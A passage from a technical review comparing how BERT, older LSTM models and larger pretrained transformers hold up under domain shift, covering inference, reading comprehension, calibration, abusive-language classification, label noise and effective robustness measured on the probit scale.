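| ESIM | 88.0 → 59.2 | 28.8 (33%) | 76.8 → 66.4 | 10.4 (14%) |
| KIM | 88.6 → 61.7 | 26.9 (30%) | 77.3 → 68.5 | 8.8 (11%) |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6 → 64.2 | 24.4 (28%) | 80.2 → 69.1 | 11.1 (14%) |
| BERT Base | 90.4 → 75.5 | 14.9 (16%) | 84.0 → 80.4 | 3.6 (4%) |

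MNLI is the harder dataset for every model, so the average over both directions is the fairer measure. By that average, the five LSTM-based models lose 18 to 20 points and BERT loses 9. Encoding the two sentences separately explains little of this difference, because ESIM compares them word by word and its average loss is almost the same as that of BiLSTM-max.

Higher accuracy on the training domain does not explain BERT's advantage on the other domain either. For training on SNLI, a least-squares line through the four models without a pretrained network (BiLSTM-max, HBMP, ESIM and KIM) rises 2.3 points on MNLI for each point on SNLI, but it predicts only 65.4% for BERT on MNLI, 10.1 points below BERT's actual score. For training on MNLI and testing on SNLI, BERT scores 7.5 points more than predicted. Four models are few for fitting a line, and BERT lies outside their range. But to reach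 BERT's score from KIM's, the line would have to rise by almost eight points on MNLI for each point on SNLI.

ESIM + ELMo includes a pretrained network but has little of BERT's advantage. It ties with KIM on SNLI and leads it by 2.5 points on MNLI. It scores 3.0 points above the same lines' prediction on MNLI and 0.9 points below it on SNLI. This is evidence against the idea that any pretraining is enough, though ELMo differs from BERT in architecture, pretraining objective and pretraining text.

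*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) repeated the shift from SNLI to MNLI with five training runs per model. Average accuracy fell from 88.3% to 60.9% for ESIM, from 90.0% to 73.5% for BERT Base and from 91.2% to 78.8% for RoBERTa Base. BERT's lead over ESIM on MNLI was 12.6 points, which is less than the 16.3 points that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found but far too large to come from an unlucky run.

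Losses this large are puzzling, because models barely lose accuracy between genres within MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis were surprised that models trained on MNLI did so poorly on SNLI's simple captions. They suggest that the two datasets may contain different annotation artifacts, which are patterns left by the people who wrote the second sentences. Earlier research had shown that a classifier can often guess the label from the second sentence alone. If the models used such patterns, part of BERT's advantage may come from relying on them less, rather than from handling a new genre better.

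### A change in the labels

The third dataset, SICK, separates changes in text from changes in labeling. Its sentence pairs, about 10,000 in total, were built automatically from image captions and video descriptions, so the text resembles SNLI's, but the labels follow a different rule.

After training on SNLI, BERT scores 56.9% on SICK and the other five models score between 53.1% and 56.7%. BERT's loss of 33.5 points, or 37% of its SNLI score, is no smaller than theirs. After training on MNLI, BERT scores 55.0%, less than a point above BiLSTM-max and HBMP at 54.1%. Its loss of 29.0 points is the largest of the six. Training on both datasets together raises BERT's score only to 59.1%.

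An example from SNLI suggests why. The first sentence describes a tattooed man staring to one side, and the second says that a man with no tattoos is getting a massage. The pair is labeled a contradiction, which makes sense only if both sentences describe the same man. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis observe that SICK's notion of contradiction is narrower and closer to the logical one. In a typical SICK pair, one sentence says that no man is pushing a bicycle and the other says that one man is.

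A different labelling rule changes the correct label for a given input, P(Y | X), but not the inputs. A model that had learned SNLI's rule perfectly would still have answers marked wrong on SICK, however well it handled unfamiliar text. The equal scores on SICK are therefore weak evidence against BERT's robustness to new text.

However, they don't prove that the labels caused the whole loss. SICK's automatic construction also produced unusual sentence pairs, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis didn't train a model on SICK because it is small. Without such a model, the target drop can't be calculated, so we don't know how difficult the test set is.

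### Reading comprehension across datasets

BERT's advantage on inference almost disappears on reading comprehension when measured by the generalization gap. In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) compared BERT Base with DocQA, the GloVe-based recurrent model that also appears in the 2020 benchmark. They trained both on 75,000 questions from each of several datasets and measured exact match on the others.

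Five of these datasets allow a balanced comparison. SQuAD uses Wikipedia paragraphs and NewsQA uses CNN articles. SearchQA and TriviaQA pair trivia questions with web page snippets. HotpotQA questions require combining information from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The table shows eight of the twenty possible shifts between the five datasets and the average of all twenty, with negative losses indicating gains.

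| Training → test | DocQA | Loss | BERT Base | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → NewsQA | 68.0 → 23.4 | 44.6 (66%) | 78.0 → 31.8 | 46.2 (59%) |
| NewsQA → SQuAD | 36.5 → 41.9 | −5.4 (−15%) | 46.0 → 60.4 | −14.4 (−31%) |
| SQuAD → HotpotQA | 68.0 → 7.6 | 60.4 (89%) | 78.0 → 11.8 | 66.2 (85%) |
| HotpotQA → SQuAD | 22.5 → 38.3 | −15.8 (−70%) | 24.2 → 54.5 | −30.3 (−125%) |
| SQuAD → SearchQA | 68.0 → 9.5 | 58.5 (86%) | 78.0 → 8.4 | 69.6 (89%) |
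| SearchQA → SQuAD | 51.3 → 17.4 | 33.9 (66%) | 52.2 → 23.3 | 28.9 (55%) |
| SearchQA → TriviaQA | 51.3 → 50.3 | 1.0 (2%) | 52.2 → 53.2 | −1.0 (−2%) |
| TriviaQA → SearchQA | 58.9 → 38.5 | 20.4 (35%) | 60.7 → 39.2 | 21.5 (35%) |
| Average of all 20 | 47.4 → 21.6 | 25.8 (54%) | 52.2 → 27.0 | 25.2 (48%) |

Both models score higher when they move to SQuAD from NewsQA or HotpotQA, because SQuAD is easier. Averaging over all twenty shifts balances such differences in difficulty. On average, BERT loses 25.2 points and DocQA loses 25.8, nearly the same amount. BERT leads by 4.8 points on the datasets the models were trained on and by 5.4 on the others.

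BERT's loss is smaller as a share of the starting score, at 48% against 54% for DocQA. Talmor and Berant also use ratios when they conclude that BERT improves generalization substantially, by 21.2% on average. Their conclusion is correct for a developer who wants the most right answers on new data, since BERT scores higher in 19 of the 20 shifts and DocQA scores higher only from SQuAD to SearchQA. But the two models lose the same number of points, which one would expect if BERT were better at reading comprehension everywhere but no better at adapting. The two measures disagree because a loss of 25 points is a smaller share of a higher score, and neither measure is right for all purposes.

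The content of BERT's pretraining text also seems to matter. Talmor and Berant tested TriviaQA questions with two kinds of context, web snippets and Wikipedia pages. For models trained on the other four datasets, BERT's average lead over DocQA is 5.4 points with snippets and 9.1 points with Wikipedia. When both models train on TriviaQA itself, the lead is 1.8 points with snippets and 8.5 with Wikipedia. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, possibly on some of the same pages, so this text is new to it only in the sense that no labelled training question came from it. The larger lead with Wikipedia favours pretraining over architecture as the explanation, because self-attention does not depend on where a passage was published.

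### A pretrained LSTM on four question-answering datasets

In *MultiQA*, BERT differs from the older model in both pretraining and architecture. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) compared BERT Base with an LSTM-based reader built on ELMo, which is also pretrained. They trained each model on SQuAD and tested it on four other datasets. QuAC contains a student's questions from a dialogue about a Wikipedia article. QA-SRL asks about the roles in a sentence, such as who did something to whom, and QA-ZRE asks for facts about a person or thing. The scores are F1.

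| Test dataset | ELMo | Loss | BERT Base | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (training domain) | 81.8 | – | 86.5 | – |
| TriviaQA | 32.9 | 48.9 (60%) | 35.6 | 50.9 (59%) |
| QuAC | 45.0 | 36.8 (45%) | 56.2 | 30.3 (35%) |
| QA-SRL | 68.7 | 13.1 (16%) | 77.5 | 9.0 (10%) |
| QA-ZRE | 60.2 | 21.6 (26%) | 55.3 | 31.2 (36%) |

The average loss is 30.1 points for ELMo and 30.4 for BERT. BERT does clearly better on QuAC and QA-SRL, while ELMo does better on QA-ZRE by 4.9 points. One possible reason is that ELMo builds word representations from characters, which might help with the unfamiliar names in QA-ZRE's questions, but Yogatama and colleagues did not test this. The TriviaQA result is uninformative because the test has only 300 questions and the two models are less than three points apart.

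These results do not isolate the effect of architecture, because the two models' pretraining also differed. Yogatama and colleagues did train a transformer with BERT's architecture from random weights, but it reached an F1 of only 14.9 on SQuAD after 500,000 training steps. With a score that low on the training domain, a test on other datasets would have revealed little.

### Confidence on unfamiliar text

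A model that makes more mistakes on a new domain may still be useful if its confidence falls accordingly, because a person can then check the low-confidence predictions. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct.

Desai and Durrett measured the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted each model's predictions into ten bins by confidence and computed

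ECE = Σₖ (bₖ / n) · |acc(k) − conf(k)|

where bₖ is the number of predictions in bin k, n is the total number, acc(k) is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf(k) is their mean confidence. Suppose that a model makes 600 of its 1,000 predictions with a mean confidence of 95% and gets 90% of them right. It makes the other 400 with a mean confidence of 65% and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

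They compared BERT Base and RoBERTa Base with ESIM and with DA, a small attention-based model, both of which use GloVe vectors. They tested two tasks besides inference. For paraphrase detection, they trained models on pairs of Quora questions (QQP) and then tested them on pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB). For commonsense reasoning, the models had to select the most plausible of four continuations of a passage, first on SWAG and then on HellaSWAG. Each cell gives the ECE on the training domain and then on the shifted domain.

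| Shift | DA | ESIM | BERT Base | RoBERTa Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | 1.0 → 8.8 | 1.3 → 12.8 | 2.5 → 7.0 | 1.9 → 3.6 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | 3.4 → 9.8 | 3.7 → 8.4 | 2.7 → 8.5 | 2.3 → 9.6 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | 6.0 → 40.4 | 7.0 → 19.6 | 2.5 → 12.6 | 1.8 → 11.9 |

On SNLI, the older models are slightly better calibrated than the transformers. On MNLI the order reverses, and ESIM's error is 3.5 times RoBERTa's.

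RoBERTa is more confident than ESIM on the unfamiliar text of MNLI, so its lower ECE does not come from greater caution. A model's ECE is at least as large as the difference between its overall accuracy and its mean confidence, because overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others can cancel in the overall figures but not in the sum over bins. ESIM has an accuracy of 60.9% on MNLI and an ECE of 12.8, so its mean confidence is at most 73.7%. RoBERTa has an accuracy of 78.8% and an ECE of 3.6, so its mean confidence is at least 75.2%. RoBERTa's confidence is better justified because its predictions are correct more often.

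The advantage does not extend to the tweets, where RoBERTa's calibration error is larger than ESIM's and BERT's is about the same. RoBERTa also loses the most accuracy, 4.4 points, while DA loses 2.5, BERT 2.6 and ESIM 3.8. But RoBERTa and BERT started higher, so they are still the most accurate on the tweets, at 86.7% and 87.6%, compared with 84.0% for ESIM.

On HellaSWAG, BERT's accuracy falls by 44.9 points, from 79.4% to 34.5%, while ESIM's falls by 20.0, from 52.1% to 32.1%. This is a poor test of domain shift because HellaSWAG's questions were designed to exploit the weaknesses of pretrained models. ESIM's accuracy also started closer to the 25% expected from random guessing, so it had less room to fall.

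Desai and Durrett then tried two corrections on the transformers. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw output scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and a constant above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With a constant fitted on the training domain, BERT's calibration error on MNLI fell from 7.0 to 3.6 and RoBERTa's from 3.6 to 1.5. Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. It cut RoBERTa's error on HellaSWAG from 11.9 to 2.1, but raised its error on SNLI from 1.9 to 6.4. The published results do not include either correction for ESIM or DA, so part of the transformers' advantage might disappear if all the models were corrected the same way.

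### Abusive language and the simple models that remain competitive

Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts, and the many public datasets for this task come from different platforms and search terms. In *How Well Do Hate Speech, Toxicity, Abusive and Offensive Language Classification Models Generalize across Datasets?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) trained BERT, ALBERT and two simpler models on each of nine such datasets and tested them on the others. The simpler models were fastText, which averages word vectors, and a support vector machine (SVM), a classical method that finds a boundary between two classes.

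They found that success on a new dataset depended most on the choice of model, its score on the training dataset and the kind of abuse. The accuracy explanation predicts that the training-dataset score would matter, although the choice of model mattered too. Classifiers for toxic, abusive or offensive language transferred better than classifiers for hate speech, probably because insults and swear words are often enough to identify such language, whereas hate speech depends more on who the target is.

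As with SICK, the labels change along with the text. Fortuna and colleagues merged similar categories before comparing datasets, but even categories with the same name can be defined differently. According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), "hate speech" in Davidson, a widely used Twitter dataset, is very different from "hate speech" in Waseem, another Twitter dataset. Models can transfer well between datasets whose creators used similar search terms.

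*Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* (Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz, 2022) uses one set of labelling guidelines for 100,000 English tweets, divided equally among religion, gender, race, politics and sports. For each pair of topics, the paper divides the score of a BERT model trained on one topic and tested on the other by the score of a model trained on the test topic itself. This ratio averaged 96% across all pairs and 91% when the test topic was gender, the hardest of the five. BERT therefore lost little performance when the topic changed but the definition of hate speech stayed the same.

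Toraman and colleagues tested only BERT across topics, so it is unknown whether a change of topic would hurt an older model more. They did compare designs on a mixture of all five topics, where BERT had an F1 of 81.6, an LSTM 79.0 and a bag-of-words model 77.9. (These are averages of the F1 for each label, weighted by how common the label is.) On a similar collection of Turkish tweets, the bag-of-words model beat the LSTM, 70.6 to 68.6, but a Turkish BERT reached 77.7.

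Later work also points to differences between datasets. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual BERT on one English dataset and tested it on another that covers English, French and Arabic. Changing the dataset reduced the score much more than changing the language. To make the labels match, they had to count every post in the second dataset as offensive unless it was labelled purely "normal", which left only 11.8% of its English test posts as inoffensive. Much of the loss may come from this mismatch.

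*Baszta* (2026), one of the few recent studies to include a bag-of-words baseline on a shifted test set, introduces a classifier for harmful Polish text based on HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT. The main baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are counts that give more weight to rarer terms. These features include word pairs and short character sequences, so the baseline uses slightly more information than a pure bag of words. The table shows macro-F1, which weights all categories equally, and micro-F1, which pools all decisions and so gives common categories more weight. Each cell gives the score on validation data, then the score on Gadzi Język, an outside test set.

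| Model | Macro-F1 | Loss | Micro-F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 86.8 → 46.2 | 40.6 (47%) | 88.3 → 64.2 | 24.1 (27%) |
| TF-IDF, naive Bayes | 71.7 → 39.3 | 32.4 (45%) | 76.3 → 69.0 | 7.3 (10%) |
| HerBERT | 91.1 → 49.6 | 41.5 (46%) | 95.9 → 77.8 | 18.1 (19%) |

HerBERT keeps the highest score throughout, but its lead over logistic regression in macro-F1 shrinks from 4.3 points to 3.4. Naive Bayes, an even simpler method, has the smallest generalization gap on both measures. The comparison is not exact, because HerBERT's outside scores use a decision threshold chosen for balance, while the baselines use thresholds tuned on the validation data. Still, the classical models train in seconds on an ordinary processor and achieve most of HerBERT's macro-F1 on the outside test.

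In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), a simple TF-IDF model outperformed gpt-oss-20b, a far larger transformer, in one of two reported settings on posts from Gab and Reddit, with 92.3% accuracy against 91.4%. In the other setting, the TF-IDF model scored 88.9% and gpt-oss-20b 91.9%. The study reports these scores for each dataset separately, so they provide no evidence about transfer to a new dataset.

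Outside abusive language, *Where are the Hidden Gems?* (2026) reports the more familiar result. Transformers trained on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow to recognise discussions of software design did better than traditional classifiers on text from other sources, but noticeably worse than they did on Stack Overflow.

### Flipped training labels

LSTMs outperform transformers in a test of robustness to wrong training labels rather than domain shift. For *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral trained ten of the models from the 2020 benchmark on SST-2 and IMDb. They deliberately reversed some of the training labels and left the evaluation labels unchanged.

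The difficulty here is label noise rather than domain shift, since the training and evaluation texts come from the same source but some training labels are wrong. A model could handle wrong labels and still fail on text from an unfamiliar source, or the reverse. The result therefore does not contradict the 2020 benchmark, despite the paper's title.

In the paper's summary by category, transformers fall from 94.25% with correct labels to 80.39% with 30% of the labels flipped, while LSTMs fall from 86.25% to 82.93%. The paper describes these figures as averages, but they are the highest scores in each category. The two transformer scores come from different models, 94.25% from RoBERTa and 80.39% from BERT Base.

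The paper has two tables of scores for individual models, and they give different results. One lists each model's maximum validation accuracy, and the other contains the figures used in the summary.

| Model | Maximum accuracy, 0% → 30% flipped | Figures behind the summary, 0% → 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec LSTM | 86.25 → 82.93 | 86.25 → 82.93 |
| GloVe LSTM | 85.91 → 81.67 | 85.74 → 81.27 |
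| BERT Base | 91.36 → 80.39 | 91.36 → 80.39 |
| BERT Large | 93.65 → 87.97 | 92.74 → 72.47 |
| RoBERTa | 94.85 → 88.65 | 94.25 → 69.75 |

The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which reaches almost 19 points for RoBERTa. The maximum may come from the best moment in training and the other figure from a later one, after the network had begun to memorise the false labels. In both tables the LSTMs lose 3.3 to 4.5 points, less than any transformer. But with 30% of the training labels reversed, the maximum accuracy of BERT Large and RoBERTa is still at least five points higher than that of either LSTM.

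## What collections of hundreds of models show about accuracy and robustness

The comparisons so far each test BERT against only a handful of older models, too few to show how well a model of a given accuracy usually does on unfamiliar text. Larger collections give a better estimate. In question answering, models' scores on the training domain predict their scores on other text so closely that BERT's higher training-domain score explains most of its smaller drop. This is the strongest evidence for the accuracy explanation, but it comes mainly from one task, and some other tasks show a different pattern.

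### Effective robustness and the probit scale

Effective robustness comes from research on images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers and found that those with higher accuracy on the standard test also tended to do better on new photographs. A high score on new photographs was therefore no sign of special robustness. To correct for this, they subtracted the score that a classifier's ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

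effective robustness = S − β(T)

T is the model's score on the training domain, S is its score on the shifted domain, and β is a curve fitted to a set of comparison models. Unlike the generalization gap, the result depends on the choice of comparison models.

Percentages are an awkward scale for this comparison because equal steps do not mean equal progress. A model that goes from 50% to 53% removes 6% of its errors, while one that goes from 94% to 97% removes half of them. The probit scale corrects for this by stretching the ends of the range. It replaces a score p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution that lies below z standard deviations. A score of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)), has a similar effect. On the probit scale, the prediction is a straight line with slope a and intercept b:

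Φ⁻¹(β(T)) = a · Φ⁻¹(T) + b

A simple case shows how such a line can arise. Suppose a classifier's evidence for the correct label is normally distributed across texts, with mean m and standard deviation 1, and the classifier is right whenever the evidence is above zero. Its accuracy is then Φ(m), and its probit score is m. If a new domain lowers m by 0.6 for every classifier, the loss in percentage points still depends heavily on starting accuracy. A classifier with 69% accuracy falls to 46%, a loss of 23 points, while one with 98% falls to 92%, a loss of 6.

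In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found nearly straight lines on this scale for many, but not all, shifts between image datasets. Models often fell on the same line even when they differed in architecture, training settings, amount of training data or length of training.

### Four new test sets for SQuAD

The largest study of this kind to include both older text models and BERT is *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020), which covers reading comprehension. The researchers built four new test sets for SQuAD by repeating the original collection process on passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passages to SQuAD's in length. For each passage, one paid worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least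 two others answered them again. The interface, instructions and worker qualification requirements were the same as for the original SQuAD.

The Wikipedia set is a control. Its articles come from the same list of 10,000 as SQuAD's but do not overlap with SQuAD's public articles. Any loss on it must come from small differences in procedure, or from developers having tuned their models to the old test questions over several years. The average difference was only 1.5 F1 points, so larger losses on the other three sets come mainly from the change of text. This design isolates the effect of that change better than *MultiQA*, where the datasets also differ in how people wrote the questions.

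Miller and colleagues then ran more than 100 models that developers had submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard, using the original weights and settings. The models range from recurrent models from 2016 to the pretrained transformers BERT and XLNet. All losses in the table are in F1 points. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that a straight line accounts for.

| Source of passages | Questions | Models' mean loss | Human loss | Slope in F1 points | R² in F1 points | R² on the probit scale |
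|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

SQuAD scores account for about 90% or more of the variation in model scores on every new test set. The slopes also explain why better models have smaller gaps. Each extra point on SQuAD goes with 1.36 extra points on the Amazon set, so the gap shrinks by 0.36 points. On the New York Times set, the slope is close to 1, so the gap hardly changes.

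The human scores come from three of the researchers, who practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. They averaged 95.1 on SQuAD, the same as the best model, XLNet. On the Amazon reviews they scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. Their 3.0-point drop is barely larger than their drop on the new Wikipedia set, so the change from encyclopedia articles to product reviews had almost no effect on their scores.

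The reviews and posts are therefore not much harder for a careful reader, and the researchers could not trace the models' losses to any obvious feature of the questions. They calculated how much each model should lose if the new sets only contained more of the kinds of question it already answered poorly. For Reddit, the actual loss was 14.0 points, but differences in answer type predicted a loss of only two to three points and differences in sentence structure predicted 1.9. Differences in the kind of reasoning required, which the researchers labelled by hand for 192 questions per set, predicted almost none of the loss.

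### How the gap shrinks along a single line

Three of the leaderboard models show how accuracy alone can make a model look more robust. The first, BiDAF, is a recurrent reader from 2016 that uses attention to link the question to the passage. The second is a later version of BiDAF that adds self-attention and vectors from ELMo, the pretrained LSTM. The third is BERT Large.

| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | Gap in F1 points | SQuAD, probit | Amazon, probit | Gap on the probit scale |
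|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 1.45 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

BERT Large loses little more than half as many F1 points as BiDAF, but on the probit scale the three models lose almost exactly the same amount. A line on that scale through BiDAF and BERT Large predicts a score of 68.8 for the ELMo model, which scored 69.2 (95% confidence interval 68.3 to 70.0). DocQA, the model from the earlier benchmarks, appears on the leaderboard as BiDAF with self-attention. Its SQuAD score of 81.0 predicts 61.4 on the Amazon reviews, and it scored 61.2.

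This line is drawn through BERT Large, so it cannot show whether BERT Large is unusually robust. The lines that Miller and colleagues fitted to the whole collection have a milder form of the same problem, because most of the models at the top are BERT, XLNet and their variants, which help determine where the lines run.

A fairer test fits the line to older models only. The leaderboard collection includes 19 single models (not ensembles of several networks) that have a published description and do not use BERT, XLNet or a pretrained language model such as ELMo. The table gives the F1 scores predicted for BERT by a least-squares line fitted to these models on the probit scale. The line for Reddit uses only 17 of them because the published Reddit results omit two. Other researchers trained the BERT Base model as a baseline, and its SQuAD score is 90.9.

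| Test set | BERT Base: predicted | Actual | Difference | BERT Large: predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 87.0 | 88.3 | +1.3 | 89.1 | 90.6 | +1.5 |
| Reddit | 78.2 | 78.1 | −0.1 | 81.3 | 81.2 | −0.1 |
| Amazon | 75.3 | 77.1 | +1.8 | 78.6 | 80.8 | +2.2 |

BERT does exactly as well on Reddit posts as its SQuAD score predicts, and slightly better than predicted on the other two sets. On the Amazon reviews, BiDAF has a gap of 21.0 points and BERT Large has a gap of 11.9. Accuracy alone would predict a gap of 14.1 for BERT Large, so accuracy accounts for 6.9 points of the 9.1-point difference between the two gaps, or about three quarters.

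The remaining 2.2 points are uncertain. The best of the 19 older models scores 86.7 on SQuAD, so the line has to extend six points beyond the data to reach BERT Large, and some of the older models lie three or four points from the line. Even if the 2.2 points are real, BERT's advantages in natural language inference and in the matched pair from IMDb were all above seven points, so the accuracy explanation fits the SQuAD results much better than it fits those.

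### Models that leave the line

A high R² across a wide range of scores still leaves room for sizeable differences between models of equal accuracy, so comparing a single matched pair can mislead in either direction. Three models have the same SQuAD score of 86.7. On the Amazon reviews, a version of BERT called BERT-Independent scores 71.8, an ensemble called DNET scores 72.0, and the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, one of the 19 older models, scores 66.6. Each of these scores has a margin of error of less than one point, so BERT leads the Reader by about five points and ties with DNET. On Reddit posts, BERT leads the Reader by 2.8 points and trails DNET by 2.1. Miller and colleagues cite no paper for DNET, so it is unclear how it differs from the Reader.

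XLNet, which had the highest SQuAD score, is the most striking outlier. On the New York Times set, its F1 falls from 95.1 to 84.4, and its exact-match score falls from 89.9 to 50.9. XLNet-123, a variant with almost the same SQuAD score, reaches an F1 of 92.8 on the same articles. XLNet's exact-match score falls much more than its F1, which suggests that it often found the right part of the passage but marked the wrong start or end of the answer. Standardising special characters and punctuation did not fix the problem. Since XLNet-123 does not share it, the cause is probably a detail of the XLNet submission rather than the architecture.

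More varied training data also moved some models above the line. The researchers tested five models from a 2019 competition in which participants trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best of them, Delphi, scores 94.7 on SQuAD, 88.0 on Reddit posts and 87.7 on Amazon reviews. SpanBERT, a BERT variant that learned the task from SQuAD alone, scores nearly the same on SQuAD, 94.6, but only 85.4 on Reddit and 84.8 on Amazon. Several of the competition models stayed close to the line, however, and Delphi was still more than four points below the human readers on the Reddit and Amazon sets.

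### A collection of more than 350 transformers

Two years later, a larger study, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), covered more kinds of shift and more ways to use a model. It evaluated more than 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. SQuAD was the training domain. The other 15 were the four new test sets and 11 existing datasets, which included trivia, film plots, school textbooks and medical articles.

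Models fine-tuned on the whole SQuAD training set followed the same trend, whether they read the whole text at once (such as BERT), generate text from left to right (such as GPT-2), or combine a reading part with a generating part (such as T5). Two training methods designed to increase robustness did not noticeably change this trend, and neither did methods that adjust only a small share of a model's weights.

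Models that had learned less from SQuAD did better on other datasets relative to their SQuAD accuracy. In zero-shot use, a model receives a passage and a question and generates an answer without any training on the task. In-context learning adds a few solved examples to the prompt (one or four in this study) but does not change the model's weights. With both methods, accuracy on the other datasets was well above the trend for fully fine-tuned models. The best fine-tuned model on SQuAD scored more than ten points higher there than the best model with in-context learning, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets.

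The amount of task training itself seems to affect robustness. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on SQuAD, effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Perhaps some of what a model learns from SQuAD helps only with SQuAD, whereas a zero-shot model learns to answer questions entirely from more varied text. Yuan and colleagues found a similar contrast in sentiment analysis. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, given examples in the prompt, scored 84.6% on Amazon reviews, six points less than their fine-tuned T5-large. On DynaSent, the collection of deliberately difficult sentences, it scored 74.9%, more than 27 points higher than T5-large. Yuan and colleagues caution that the pretraining data of large language models may have included some of the test data.

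Results on SearchQA, a dataset of trivia questions with web snippets, differed from the averages. Progress on SQuAD brought smaller gains there, and zero-shot use and in-context learning had no advantage except in two large models, GPT-J and OPT-175B. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned most models only once, but six repeated runs of RoBERTa Large differed little in average effective robustness, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

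Every model in the study is a pretrained transformer, which limits its use for comparing BERT with an LSTM. The shared trend shows that differences among pretrained transformers matter little after full fine-tuning, but not whether an LSTM, or a transformer without pretraining, would lie on the same line. Only the 2020 leaderboard collection provides that comparison, and only for SQuAD.

### Relations that bend or reverse

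On other tasks, higher accuracy in the training domain does not always bring higher accuracy elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues varied the accuracy of pretrained transformers by changing the model's size, the number of training steps, the number of labelled examples and the share of trainable weights. They then plotted each model's score on the training domain against its score on each shifted dataset.

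For sentiment analysis, recognising names in text and most shifts in detecting toxic language, the points lay near straight, rising lines with slopes below 1. The gap therefore widened as the models improved, the opposite of what happened with the Amazon questions. Part of the reason may be that the plots include barely trained models, which do poorly everywhere and so have almost no gap. Even so, higher accuracy does not explain smaller gaps in general, because on shifts with slopes below 1 we would expect BERT to have a larger gap than a weaker model.

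In question answering, scores on the shifted datasets rose slowly at first, then much faster once the SQuAD score passed a certain point. Awadalla and colleagues found a similar pattern on DROP, a dataset that often requires arithmetic or counting, where the change came at a SQuAD score of about 70. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work only on the training data and later acquire more general knowledge of the task.

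A bend can make a model appear effectively robust. If the comparison models all lie on the flat part, a straight line fitted to them predicts too low a score for a model on the steep part. This weakens the earlier evidence from natural language inference. BERT lay beyond the range of the models used to fit the line, so some of its apparent advantage might come from a relation that steepens at higher accuracy. This objection doesn't apply to the matched pair on IMDb, because that comparison involves no extrapolation.

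In most of the natural language inference shifts, accuracy on the shifted dataset followed a V shape, first falling and then recovering as accuracy on MNLI rose. One example is ANLI, whose sentence pairs people wrote to fool existing models. Yuan and colleagues attribute the fall to shortcuts such as counting the words that two sentences share. A model that learns this shortcut improves on MNLI but does worse where the shortcut fails, until it becomes good enough to judge the sentences by their meaning. On ANLI, though, accuracy stays between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels, so the V reflects small differences between models that all perform poorly.

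Accuracy on AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments that the researchers had altered automatically to deceive a classifier, fell steadily as accuracy on the original comments rose, and never recovered. This is an extreme case because the alterations target the patterns that classifiers rely on. Miller and colleagues also found a looser relation on adversarial questions than on natural text. R² on the probit scale was 0.82 when they tested the SQuAD models on passages with an added misleading sentence, compared with 0.94 for the Amazon reviews. The evidence for a reliable line is therefore stronger for ordinary changes of source than for tests designed to defeat the models.

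### When models have different training data

Effective robustness also depends on which training-domain test is used. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that a single reference test set is misleading when models were trained on different data. Their examples are image classifiers, some trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and others on captioned images from the web. Earlier studies had used ImageNet accuracy as the reference for both.

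Using ImageNet accuracy as the baseline favours the web-trained models. ImageNet's test set comes from the same source as the other models' training data, but not the web-trained models', so it understates a web-trained model's accuracy on its own kind of data. The fitted line then predicts too low a score for that model under shift, which makes it appear unusually robust. Shi and colleagues instead predicted each model's score from its accuracy on several test sets that together covered the training data of all the models, and the web-trained models' apparent advantage shrank.

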